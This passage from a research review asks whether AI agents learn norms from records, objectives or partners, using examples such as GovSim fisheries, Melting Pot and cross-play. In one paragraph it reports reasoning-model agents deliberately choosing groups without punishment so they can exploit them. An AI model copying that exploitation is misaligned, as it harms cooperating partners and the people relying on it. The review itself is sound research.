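where β is a number between 0 and 1. The paper does not give its value. With β = 0.5, the two mistaken chieftains fall to 0.5 each, so together they now only equal Ophilia. If the newcomer harvests bananas once more and receives more criticism, they fall to 0.25 each, and Ophilia outweighs them by 1 to 0.5.

The algorithm also limits how many mistakes the newcomer can make. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. If one chieftain's rulings always match the community's reactions, that chieftain keeps a weight of 1, so with n chieftains the number of mistakes M must satisfy n(3/4)ᴹ ≥ 1. With five chieftains, the newcomer makes at most five mistakes, whether the rulings concern five fruits or five thousand. An agent that learned about each fruit separately would have no such limit.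 This is the best theoretical reason to expect rulings to help with transfer, although it depends on the language model judging the community's reactions correctly.

*Normative Modules* reports two early experiments with GPT-4 as the language model, scripted background agents and three repetitions of each condition. In one, a single chieftain called for apples, but the community harvested a different fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain when there was only one background agent. With five, it almost never did, while a newcomer without the module still harvested many apples. In the other experiment, the community followed one of several chieftains, who called for apples. Apples made up at least 90% of what the newcomer with the module harvested in every condition, while the newcomer without it often failed to settle on them.

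The module clearly helped, but the experiments do not show that the newcomer had learned whom to follow. In the results, the ruling that the community obeys is always for apples, so an agent that had only learned to harvest apples, or that copied its neighbours, would do just as well. Some of the criticism may also have revealed whom to follow, since one sample message to a member includes the phrase "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". A better test would be for Ophilia to change her ruling to plums one morning, with the newcomer choosing first. Only an agent that had learned to follow her would harvest plums before seeing anyone else do so.

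### Longer records and more varied ones

None of these experiments directly tests whether a record helps a norm transfer to a new situation. NormGym tests transfer, but the newcomer takes only its final belief into the new building, not its record of the café. Agents in both NormGym and the debates also used their records poorly, so the case for records has to be based on what agents could infer from them.

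The variety of the record matters more here than its length. Suppose doors differ in colour, side, size, material and floor, with two options for each, giving 32 kinds of door. The newcomer assumes that the norm bans a single option, such as red or left, so there are ten possible rules. After a penalty at one door, only the five rules that would ban that door remain. If someone then passes freely through a door that differs from the first only in colour, this eliminates four of the five and leaves only the ban on the first door's colour. But if the second door differs from the first in all five respects, free passage through it eliminates none of the five rules, however often it is repeated.

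With a long record, the newcomer can also choose correctly without learning the rule. Suppose it has seen what happens at 31 of the 32 kinds of door and now meets the last one. Five recorded kinds differ from this one in just one respect, and four of those share its colour. The newcomer can follow the majority of these five and be right without noticing that colour matters. This counts as success on a new case, but it depends on the record containing nearly every other case.

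The shortcut fails if a whole group of cases is missing. Suppose red doors are banned and the record covers 24 kinds of door, which is every kind except red ones upstairs. The closest matches for a red door upstairs are the same door on the ground floor, which is forbidden, and a blue door upstairs, which is permitted, so they tie. A newcomer that has narrowed the ten rules down to one can still tell that it should not use the door. But this depends on its assumption that the norm bans a single option, because all 24 entries would fit equally well with a ban on red doors only on the ground floor.

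## Does knowing the underlying objective help a norm transfer?

The argument for giving agents the objective of a norm, meaning the payoff or purpose it serves, is that they can then extend the norm to cases the rule does not cover. For example, a newcomer's record might show that red doors are banned downstairs but include no red doors upstairs. The newcomer cannot tell from this record whether the ban applies upstairs too. It could tell if it knew that red doors set off the fire alarm, because a red door upstairs would do the same.

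### Ten tonnes each, or half the lake

In the lake example from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five fishers share 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each season, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. Their norm is to catch 10 tonnes each, so they take 50 tonnes and the remaining 50 double, refilling the lake.

Suppose a disease now cuts the stock to 60 tonnes. Fishers who have memorised the number still take 10 tonnes each, leaving 10 in the lake. These double to 20, less than half of what the group will try to catch next season, and the lake is soon empty. Fishers who know the norm is meant to preserve the stock, and work out that this means leaving half, take 6 tonnes each. The remaining 30 tonnes double to 60, so they can take the same catch every season.

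In general, if the stock is h and every tonne left in the lake becomes g tonnes, the largest catch x that does not shrink the stock satisfies g(h − x) = h, which gives

x = h(1 − 1/g).

When the fish double, g is 2 and x is half the stock. The table shows each fisher's catch in tonnes under three versions of the norm.

| Situation | "Take 10 tonnes" | "Leave half" | "Don't let the stock shrink" |
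|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes, five fishers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 tonnes, five fishers | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 tonnes, six fishers | 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 tonnes, five fishers, remaining fish increase by only half | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

All three versions fit every season in which five fishers found a full lake and the fish doubled, so records of such seasons aren't enough to distinguish them. The last row shows that "leave half" also works only under certain conditions.

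Keeping the stock from shrinking may not be the final aim either. If the fishers want to catch as much fish as possible over the years, they should take only 2 tonnes each for one season after the fall. The remaining 50 tonnes would double to a full lake, and they could go back to taking 10 each. After two seasons they would have caught 12 tonnes each, the same as if they had taken 6 each season, and from the third season on they would be ahead. How far an agent can extend the norm depends on which of these purposes it knows.

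### What a purpose leaves open

The purpose determines the total catch but not how the fishers divide it. They could take equal shares or take turns, with two members fishing each season, and a newcomer has to learn from the group which rule it uses. Anagnou and Salge give the example of sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer split the harvest. This spreads the risk of a bad year, which helps explain why such contracts are common. But in survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

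Arbitrary norms have no purpose to reason from. Nothing about exam questions explains why a group in Wynn and colleagues' debates writes "brimble" for "because", so a newcomer that looks for a reason will find none or invent one. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm without giving a reason, and a norm such as moving only on even-numbered turns has no reason to give.

An agent that knows the payoffs, unlike one that has only stored "take 10 tonnes", can also work out when it would gain by breaking the norm. Suppose the lake is full and the group will go on sharing half the stock equally, whatever happens. A fisher who takes one extra tonne leaves 49 tonnes in the lake, which double to 98. Each fisher's share then falls from 10 tonnes to 9.8 in every remaining season. The offender would lose 2 tonnes to gain 1 if ten seasons remained, but would gain overall if fewer than five remained,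 unless the group punished the offence.

Some agents do seem to use such opportunities. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents running on models tuned for reasoning systematically chose the other group and exploited it. The prompts explained the payoffs to all the agents, so the reasoning models may have been better at seeing what the payoffs implied, although the models also differ in other ways.

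Yehia and colleagues built agents that move through a simulated town with traffic rules. The agents assess whether breaking a rule is legitimate separately from whether it is beneficial. A violation is legitimate if complying would cause real harm, the violation is no larger than necessary and no permitted action would achieve the same result. If the legitimacy score is below an agent's threshold, its instructions require it to comply, however great the benefit. A pedestrian may therefore cross against a red signal to escape a fire, but not to save time. This lets agents make exceptions without allowing every beneficial violation. But the researchers wrote the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can learn them from a group.

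An incomplete objective can also mislead. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that multiply according to the reward their actions earn. If the environment rewards only finished tasks, selection favours a policy based solely on finishing them, which may fail when proper conduct also matters.

The newcomer may also guess the purpose wrongly. Five fishers who take 10 tonnes each might be protecting the stock or making sure that nobody gets more than anyone else. A newcomer that assumes the purpose is equal shares will still consider 10 tonnes each acceptable when the stock falls to 60 tonnes.

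In an experiment Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog, the reasons models learned for a set of preferences determined what transferred. Researchers first taught models different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained them all on the same examples of those preferences. Each model then showed the values behind its own explanation in areas such as literature, transport and art. An agent that infers the wrong reason for a norm could therefore behave correctly in familiar cases but apply the mistaken reason in new ones.

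### GovSim and the question "what if everyone did that?"

Piatti and colleagues' lake is part of GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. The agents know how the resource regrows and can discuss each month's harvest afterwards. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 units. So the agents had the facts they needed to work out a sustainable norm, but most of the 15 models used up the resource within a few months. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs.

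An agent can know an objective and still be unable to work out what it requires. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' inability to predict the long-term effects of greedy choices. When they asked the models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time.

The researchers then tried a technique based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Through a line added to each agent's memory, they told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival rose by four months on average, and the total gain rose by 29 units.

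This is weaker evidence for reasoning from a purpose than it appears, because the program recalculates the amount each month and puts it in the hint. If the stock fell to 60 tonnes, the hint would already contain the new limit, so an agent that simply obeyed the hint would seem to have extended the norm by itself.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model, with and without the hint. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the fishery lasted one month without the hint and all 12 with it. With GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it lasted 12 months even without the hint. GPT-4o still benefited from the hint because it had been fishing too little, and the total catch per agent rose from 71 to 116 tonnes, out of a possible 120. With two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, the fishery collapsed after a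 month either way, which suggests that these models could not use the calculation even when the hint did it for them.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) runs GovSim without the hint or the monthly discussion, so each agent has to work out the consequences alone.

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models they tried in both settings, three lasted 12 months at the lake and eight did in the house. An agent that reasoned purely from the underlying problem should do equally well in both. In the house, the agents discussed taking turns, as people often do with chores, so some of them may have relied on a familiar routine.

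### When the lake shrinks

Piatti and colleagues left testing a sudden fall in the fish stock for future work. The closest test so far is Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which used eight newer models in a version of the fishery where each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. The lake's capacity either stays at 100 units or falls to 65 or 56. Groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs at a capacity of 100, 5% at 65 and none at 56.

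An agent could apply the purpose of the norm perfectly and still starve, so these failures don't show that the agents kept using an old number. At a capacity of 65, leaving half the stock gives each agent 6.5 units, so the group survives only if it has saved enough while fish were plentiful. At 56, each agent gets 5.6 units, and fishing alone cannot feed everyone. A fairer test of transfer would shrink the stock but leave enough for everyone to live on.

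In another part of the study, the agents could write laws and vote on them. At the lowest capacity, letting them reason at greater length raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5% of runs. All 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. Reasoning from a purpose can thus produce solutions very different from the original norm, which the group's members might not accept.

### Agents that have to discover the payoffs

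Other researchers have withheld the objective. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues place ten agents at a lake without telling them how their effort translates into payoffs. The agents decide how hard to fish, see how some of the others are doing, and can punish one another at a cost to themselves. Each round, they also propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish run out or an agent starves.

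The fish population regrows fastest when the harvest leaves it at half the lake's capacity K, producing a surplus of rK/4, where r is the growth rate. Gupta and colleagues used a harsh lake with r = 0.2 and a rich one with r = 0.6, which can supply three times as much fish. A catch that the rich lake can sustain would therefore quickly empty the harsh one.

Although the agents did not know the payoffs, their starting beliefs suggested an aim. Some began with statements such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with statements such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". At the harsh lake, groups on the larger models survived longer when they began with the conserving beliefs. At the rich lake, some conserving groups on smaller models fished too little and starved. Conservation is a suitable aim at both lakes, but it doesn't specify how much to fish at either.

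Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation to see what sustained cooperation. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 in the baseline runs. Groups that could only vote lasted much longer if they started out selfish, at 38.2 rounds. A norm that the group has put into words can therefore work without anyone knowing the exact payoffs.

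The study doesn't show whether knowing the payoffs would have helped, because no group was told them. No group moved from one lake to the other, either. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly because language models may have learned in training how to cooperate in standard games. Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is another way to test for such recall.

An agent can sometimes infer the objective from past moves and payoffs. In an experiment from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents see everyone's past moves and a noisy version of their own payoffs, but not the payoff table. Each agent has a list of possible tables and updates their probabilities as it plays. The aim is for agents to learn only the payoffs that affect their decisions along the path of play, not the whole table.

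That limit would matter when the situation changes. Fishers who have always taken 50 tonnes from a full lake know that the remaining 50 become 100, but however many years they comply, they can't tell whether the stock doubles or grows by a fixed 50 tonnes per season. If they once take 60 tonnes and find 80 in the lake next season, they can rule out the fixed gain, which would have restored the lake to 90, and so better understand the purpose of their norm.

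### Reasons and stored answers in new games

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) compared how well language-model agents with theory-based instructions and agents with stored answers predict human choices in unfamiliar games. In the game used for fitting, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. According to the theory, people differ in how many of these steps they think ahead.

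One set of agents had instructions about how many steps to think ahead, and another had instructions to always pick a particular number. From each set, Manning and Horton chose the mixture of agents that best matched the choices of 108 people, then tested it on two variants of the game. In one, players receive a flat 17 shekels for any request below 20, plus the bonus if they win it. In the other, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus against one who asks for 11. The table shows the KL divergence between the agents' choices and people's choices, which is 0 for a perfect match.

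| Agents' instructions | Original game | Flat payment | Extra way to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the game's rules | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Think a certain number of steps ahead | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Always pick a particular number | 0 | Worse than 0.93 | Worse than 0.95 |

The agents with fixed numbers matched the original game perfectly and did worst on both variants, as one would expect from memorisation. The theory-based agents were less accurate on the original game but adapted to the new payoffs. Manning and Horton later tested the theory-based agents on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. In the average game, these agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as agents without special instructions did.

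The theory had to be relevant to the game to help. Manning and Horton also tried agents that played historical figures. The best mixture, mostly agents playing Julius Caesar, hardly improved on the uninstructed agents in the original game and did worse than them on the variants.

These agents were predicting how people play, and no group was enforcing a norm on them. The researchers also gave them the theory. A newcomer to the fishing group would be in a similar position if someone told it in advance that the norm protects the stock.

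### Payoffs written into the prompt

Many simulations give agents both a goal and instructions for achieving it. In one that Anagnou and Salge discuss, agents are told to "maximize the number of units" they have at the end. Anagnou and Salge object that the results then follow largely from the payoffs, as mathematical models of cooperation would predict. Such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which goals they would pursue if they were given none.

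The objection also affects how to interpret success in a new situation. An agent that knows how fish reproduce and wants a large catch over many seasons could, on its first day, work out a sensible catch for a stock of 60 tonnes without having learned anything from the group. To show that a norm has transferred, an experiment therefore needs a comparison agent that knows the payoffs but has no experience of the norm. If both agents do equally well, knowing the payoffs is enough to explain the result.

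The objection is weaker when an experiment asks what knowing the objective adds, because the stated payoff is then the thing being tested. But a result with exact payoffs may not apply where the objective is vague. Anagnou and Salge describe a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. They propose comparing agents given vague instructions like this with agents given explicit payoffs, to reveal what the models' training contributes.

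### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to give some simulated agents the record and others the objective, then test both groups on new situations. The closest comparisons come from training single models on examples with and without reasons.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small language model to put its final answers in a box. All the training examples were maths problems, while the test covered other questions, such as requests for gift advice. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every example also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

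That sentence states a general rule, not a purpose, so the experiment resembles telling a newcomer the norm. A neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes also raised the rate to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of a purpose. Models trained on advice that explicitly considered animal suffering showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than models trained on similar advice that gave ordinary practical reasons.

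Anthropic found a similar contrast when it tried to reduce misbehaviour in its models. Training on dilemmas like those in one test improved behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the principles its models should follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, improved behaviour even in very different situations.

None of these models had to learn a norm from a group, and the training changed the models themselves instead of giving them a record to consult. The results make it plausible that, when a norm has an objective, knowing it would help simulated agents apply the norm to new situations. It is unknown whether this would help more than a varied record. Testing that would require an experiment in which agents receive the record, the objective, both or neither.

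## Does a norm learned with one group work with another?

Agents that train together learn one another's timing and routes as well as the rule they all follow. They can then coordinate perfectly among themselves but fail with an agent they didn't train with, because it follows the same rule differently or follows another rule. Testing an agent in a new building doesn't reveal this problem if the other agents there behave like the ones it trained with.

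### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with the same partners throughout. Whichever way of coordinating gains an early lead becomes the best one to learn. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that the resulting conventions are often arbitrary and useless with partners from outside the training group. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

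Pairing agents from separate runs is known as cross-play, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it as a cheap way to estimate how well agents might coordinate with people. The results form a matrix with the entries

X_ij = J(π_i, π_j),

where π_i is the policy of agent i, meaning the way it chooses its actions, and J is the joint return, the total reward that the pair can expect. The diagonal of the matrix contains the self-play scores.

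Suppose two agents pass each other ten times in the corridor from the adaptive play example. They avoid a collision if both keep right or both keep left, and they earn 1 point for each pass without one. One policy always keeps right and another always keeps left. A third keeps right on the first pass, then copies what its partner did on the previous pass.

| | Keeps right | Keeps left | Starts right, then copies |
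|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keeps left | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Starts right, then copies | 10 | 9 | 10 |

All three policies score 10 in self-play, so their training results look identical. When paired with the other policies, the copier averages 9.5, the policy that keeps right averages 5, and the policy that keeps left averages 4.5. Hu and colleagues' cross-play score is the average of the off-diagonal cells, here about 6.3.

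The score depends on which agents are paired. Separate runs of the same program may differ only in their random starting point, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions whether pairing agents from such runs is a hard enough test.

Hu and colleagues' remedy trains agents to do well even if someone swaps equivalent options, such as left and right. For the robots, this favours slowing down over swerving. It helps two strangers coordinate without a convention, but a newcomer to a group that already keeps left needs to learn the group's convention.

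### Visitors and residents in Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) presented Melting Pot, the first large test of RL agents with strangers, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. It has 21 simulated environments and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in an environment for any length of time, but they meet the background agents only in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates the effect of unfamiliar individuals, because the environment is already familiar.

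The agents under test outnumber the strangers in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. Many visitor-mode scenarios test whether a visitor can pick up the local convention by watching, without further training.

In one environment, a pure coordination game, eight agents collect items of three kinds (A, B and C) and score when they meet another agent that has collected the same kind. The table shows the average points per agent for three training methods. The last column is for agents that trained directly in the test scenario.

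| Who else is present | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Trained in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training group | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | – |
| The training group and one stranger | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Seven strangers who collect A | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Seven strangers who collect B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Seven strangers who collect C | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The resident scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with strangers, because six of an agent's seven possible partners are still familiar. An agent that scored nothing with the stranger could still expect roughly six-sevenths of 4.4, or 3.8 points.

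The visitor scores are much lower, although an agent only had to notice what everyone around it was collecting. What the agents had learned instead is less clear. An agent that had learned only to collect A would do well among strangers who collect A and badly among the others. The A3C agents' scores tend towards this pattern, but the OPRE agents did about equally badly with every group. They may have relied on cues from one another to settle on an item in each episode. The agents in the last column show that higher scores were possible, but each trained with a group that always collected the same item, so their scores don't show that they had learned to work out what a group was collecting.

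Agents can also fail because their training partners were too cooperative. In a stag hunt, two agents earn most if both hunt the stag, but hunting a hare is safer. OPRE agents that shared their rewards in training earned 41.6 points each with one another, while ordinary OPRE agents earned 29.5. Among strangers who hunted hares, the reward-sharing agents earned only 2.4 points, while the ordinary agents earned 26.4. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to training only with cooperative partners.

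In another test, copies of a single agent fill every position. OPRE agents in a chemistry game averaged 237.9 points with their training group and between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with strangers, but only 1.5 with copies of themselves. Some had specialised in one part of the work and depended on others to do the rest, so they could fail even with partners that had exactly the same habits.

### From one partner to a community

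People also form habits with particular partners, but they gradually learn which of those habits other people will understand. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark in which speakers repeatedly described unfamiliar figures to a listener. Over six rounds, their long descriptions shrank to short labels. When a new listener took over, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again.

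Fay and colleagues found a more gradual change in groups of eight, where each person played a drawing game with all seven others in turn. People started afresh with the first few new partners, but with later ones their first drawings were already closer to those they had settled on before. The experiment had only four groups.

Hawkins and colleagues explain both results with two levels of belief. For each partner k, a person has a belief about φ_k, the meanings that this partner gives to words. Above these is a belief about Θ, which describes how meanings are distributed in the whole community. After observing the behaviour D_k of partner k, the person updates both together:

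P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ).

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method, this multiplies a likelihood by a prior. The prior now combines the earlier belief about the community, P(Θ), with how likely such a partner would be in that community, P(φ_k | Θ). To update the general belief, the person combines the data from all partners and averages over the remaining uncertainty about each one. If several partners turn out to be alike, the person expects the next stranger to be like them.

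In a simplified version of the corridor, each person k always keeps to the same side, φ_k, and a share Θ of the community keeps right. The newcomer starts out treating every value of Θ as equally likely. After meeting n partners who all keep right, the newcomer assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next stranger will too.

| The newcomer's experience | Probability that a stranger keeps right |
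|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 30 passes with one partner, who keeps right | 0.67 |
| Three passes with each of ten partners, who all keep right | 0.92 |
| Three passes with each of ten partners, five of whom keep right | 0.50 |

In the second and third rows, the newcomer has seen the same number of passes, all on the right. But 30 passes with one partner are evidence about only one member of the community, so the newcomer can be certain about that partner and still unsure about everyone else.

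The general belief also covers how much people vary. The first and last rows both give a 0.50 probability that a stranger keeps right, but in the last row the newcomer knows that people differ. Meeting one more person who keeps right would raise that probability only to 0.54, compared with 0.67 for a newcomer without experience. The experienced newcomer should therefore watch each new partner instead of assuming that everyone is alike.

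An agent with only one of the two levels would have trouble with some partners. Mukherjee and colleagues' drivers cannot tell partners apart, so they cannot keep right with one and left with another. An agent with beliefs only about individuals would have no expectations about how a stranger will behave. Hawkins and colleagues note that their model can also include intermediate levels for sub-communities, which would let a person learn that the office staff keep right while the cleaners keep left.

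### Training with partners that can change

The usual way to prepare an RL agent for strangers is to train it with a varied pool of partners. If each partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns to follow whoever it meets and never finds out that some partners would switch to a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, October 2026) adds partners that can adapt to some conventions but not to others.

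Suppose two agents pass each other 20 times, and a pair now earns 10 points per pass if both keep right, 4 if both keep left, and nothing if they choose different sides. An agent that immediately joins a partner on the left earns 80 points. One that tries the right for the first three passes earns 68 if the partner never changes, but 170 if the partner switches after those three passes. Trying the right first earns more on average if more than about 12% of partners would switch.

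Sriraman and colleagues trained a pool of partners in self-play and grouped them into conventions by comparing their rows in the cross-play matrix. They then trained adaptive partners on limited sets of these conventions, and trained the agent with both kinds of partner. They compared it with FCP, whose pool contains only fixed partners, and SyKLRBR, which also uses adaptive partners but doesn't limit them to certain conventions. All three methods used the same number of fixed partners.

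The three tasks were to match a partner's choice among eight actions, to meet at one of six landmarks, and to assemble an object in one of five ways. The table shows the results when every convention had a different value, with 100 as the highest score the task allows. Each cell gives the scores for FCP, the five-level version of SyKLRBR, and ConventionPlay.

| Task | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners, trained | Adaptive partners, hand-written |
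|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 / 37.2 / 36.6 | 24.0 / 25.7 / 52.6 | 14.9 / 15.4 / 17.2 |
| Meeting | 56.5 / 54.3 / 60.6 | 53.7 / 53.1 / 66.1 | 27.9 / 27.5 / 36.6 |
| Assembly | 38.9 / 44.3 / 44.7 | 14.5 / 3.3 / 53.7 | 24.8 / 10.1 / 58.6 |

Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. In the matching task, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds trying to move a fixed partner to a better convention, while most other methods adopted the partner's convention within one to three.

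The trained adaptive partners come from the same procedure that produced ConventionPlay's own training partners, so they may favour it. The hand-written partners are a fairer test. With them, ConventionPlay leads by only about two points in the matching task but still by a wide margin in the assembly task, where other methods often waited for their partner to commit first.

Nobody gave the agent a norm, so these gains came from its wider experience with partners. The kind of partner mattered as well as the number. In a separate experiment, self-play had produced many partners that used one easily found convention and few that used the others. Choosing partners so that each convention appeared equally often raised the score by up to 40% without adding new partners.

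The main tests used new partners, but their conventions were ones the training was meant to cover. The agent learned to identify which known convention a partner could follow. A group with a convention outside that set would be a harder test.

### Norms taken from people and tested on others

Yang, Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026) and wrote the norms into the agent. In their game, a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses points for changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains another 50, while a collision leaves the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

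Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the rest. They identified three principles:

- **Predictability:** It should soon become clear who will go first. A network estimates the probability p_i of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision), and the uncertainty is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. This is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
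- **Complementary roles:** One player should press ahead while the other gives way.
- **Advantage:** The player with the better starting position or speed should usually go first, and the driver can be bolder because a collision costs less.

The researchers put these principles into the instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions. They did the same for three other sets of instructions, then had 24 new people play 72 games each against the four networks.

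The average combined score of the agent and the person was nearly four times as high with the norms as with a bare description of the game. The score with the norms was also 43% higher than when two people played each other, and 51% higher than when the instructions told the model to predict its opponent's next move. But it was only 12% higher than when the instructions made the model afraid of collisions, so most of the gain over the bare description doesn't require norms taken from people.

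All four networks imitated the same model in the same recorded situations, so differences in their experience with partners can't explain the gain. The instructions can explain it, but the version with the norms was also the only one given running estimates of both players' selfishness and of the uncertainty about the outcome, along with advice on whether to speed up at the start.

Yang and colleagues also trained two RL agents with the same random pool of opponents. Both were rewarded for their score, and the second was also rewarded for following the principles. The estimated probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The second also had the highest average score of ten agents in a tournament. This supports the norms over partner experience as the explanation, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the norms either, because the second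 agent's reward also doubled the weight on collision risk and added a bonus for the two players' combined expected score.

Broad experience still mattered in another way. Agents that imitated only the smoothest human games did worse in the tournament than agents that imitated all of them, probably because they had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. The agent with the principles didn't need to meet many partners because the researchers had already generalised from the behaviour of 96 people.

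The players also had no way to express disapproval, so what Yang and colleagues call norms are closer to conventions. The 24 new people played the same game as the first 96 and presumably shared their expectations. The study therefore shows that principles from one group can work with similar people, but it doesn't show that an agent can move to a group with different norms.

### Memorised partners or a local norm

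An agent that fails with new partners may have memorised its old ones, or it may have correctly learned a norm that the new group doesn't share. The cross-play matrix can help separate these explanations. For example, six agents might come from six separate groups, three that keep right and three that keep left. If each agent has learned its group's side, it will do well with the two others that keep the same side and badly with the remaining three. If it has only learned the habits of its training partners, it may do badly with all five.

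This works only if researchers know independently which norm each group follows. Sriraman and colleagues define compatible policies by their scores alone, so an agent that scores badly with every partner would count as having its own convention. In a simulation with sanctions, researchers can avoid this problem because they decide what the background agents penalise.

In a test set in the building with four doors, an agent that has learned to avoid red doors could meet strangers who also penalise using them and others who penalise using blue doors instead.

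| What the agent has learned | Strangers who ban red doors | Strangers who ban blue doors, first entry | The same strangers, after several penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its old partners' habits | Often fails | Often fails | Uncertain |
| The ban on red doors | Succeeds | Fails | Still fails |
| The ban, and how to learn another | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The first column distinguishes an agent that memorised its partners from one that learned a norm, provided that the strangers behave differently from the old partners. The agent's first entry among strangers who ban blue doors can't show this difference, because even the best learner has no evidence yet that the norm has changed. An average over the whole visit would mix this unavoidable mistake with later, avoidable ones.

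Finally, the agent can return to its first group. If it immediately avoids red doors again, it has learned which norm belongs to which group. If it needs new penalties first, the second norm has replaced the first.

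## Are the norms that emerge among language models learned or recalled from training?

In some simulations, a newcomer learns an existing norm or convention, while in others a group of language-model agents starts without one and develops it through play. The agents in these groups usually all run on the same model, so what they come to share could come from their interactions or from the model's training text. Researchers testing newcomers guard against recall by choosing an arbitrary norm, but they can't do that when the group chooses the norm itself.

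The dispute over this is mostly about the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name.

### Twenty-four copies of one model

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. They gain points for a match and lose points for a mismatch, as in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's game. Unlike that game, this one has no network, so any two agents can meet. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters. The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentions a group or a change of partner. The program shuffles the list of letters for every agent in every encounter.

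Agents mostly failed to agree in their first encounters, but then one letter became more common and took over. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed within about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win about equally often if the agents had no preferences. When the whole alphabet was available, groups settled on A because individual agents preferred it from the start. The results with only Q and M available are harder to explain this way, because agents without a record chose each letter about half the time. Yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. It won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a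 split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

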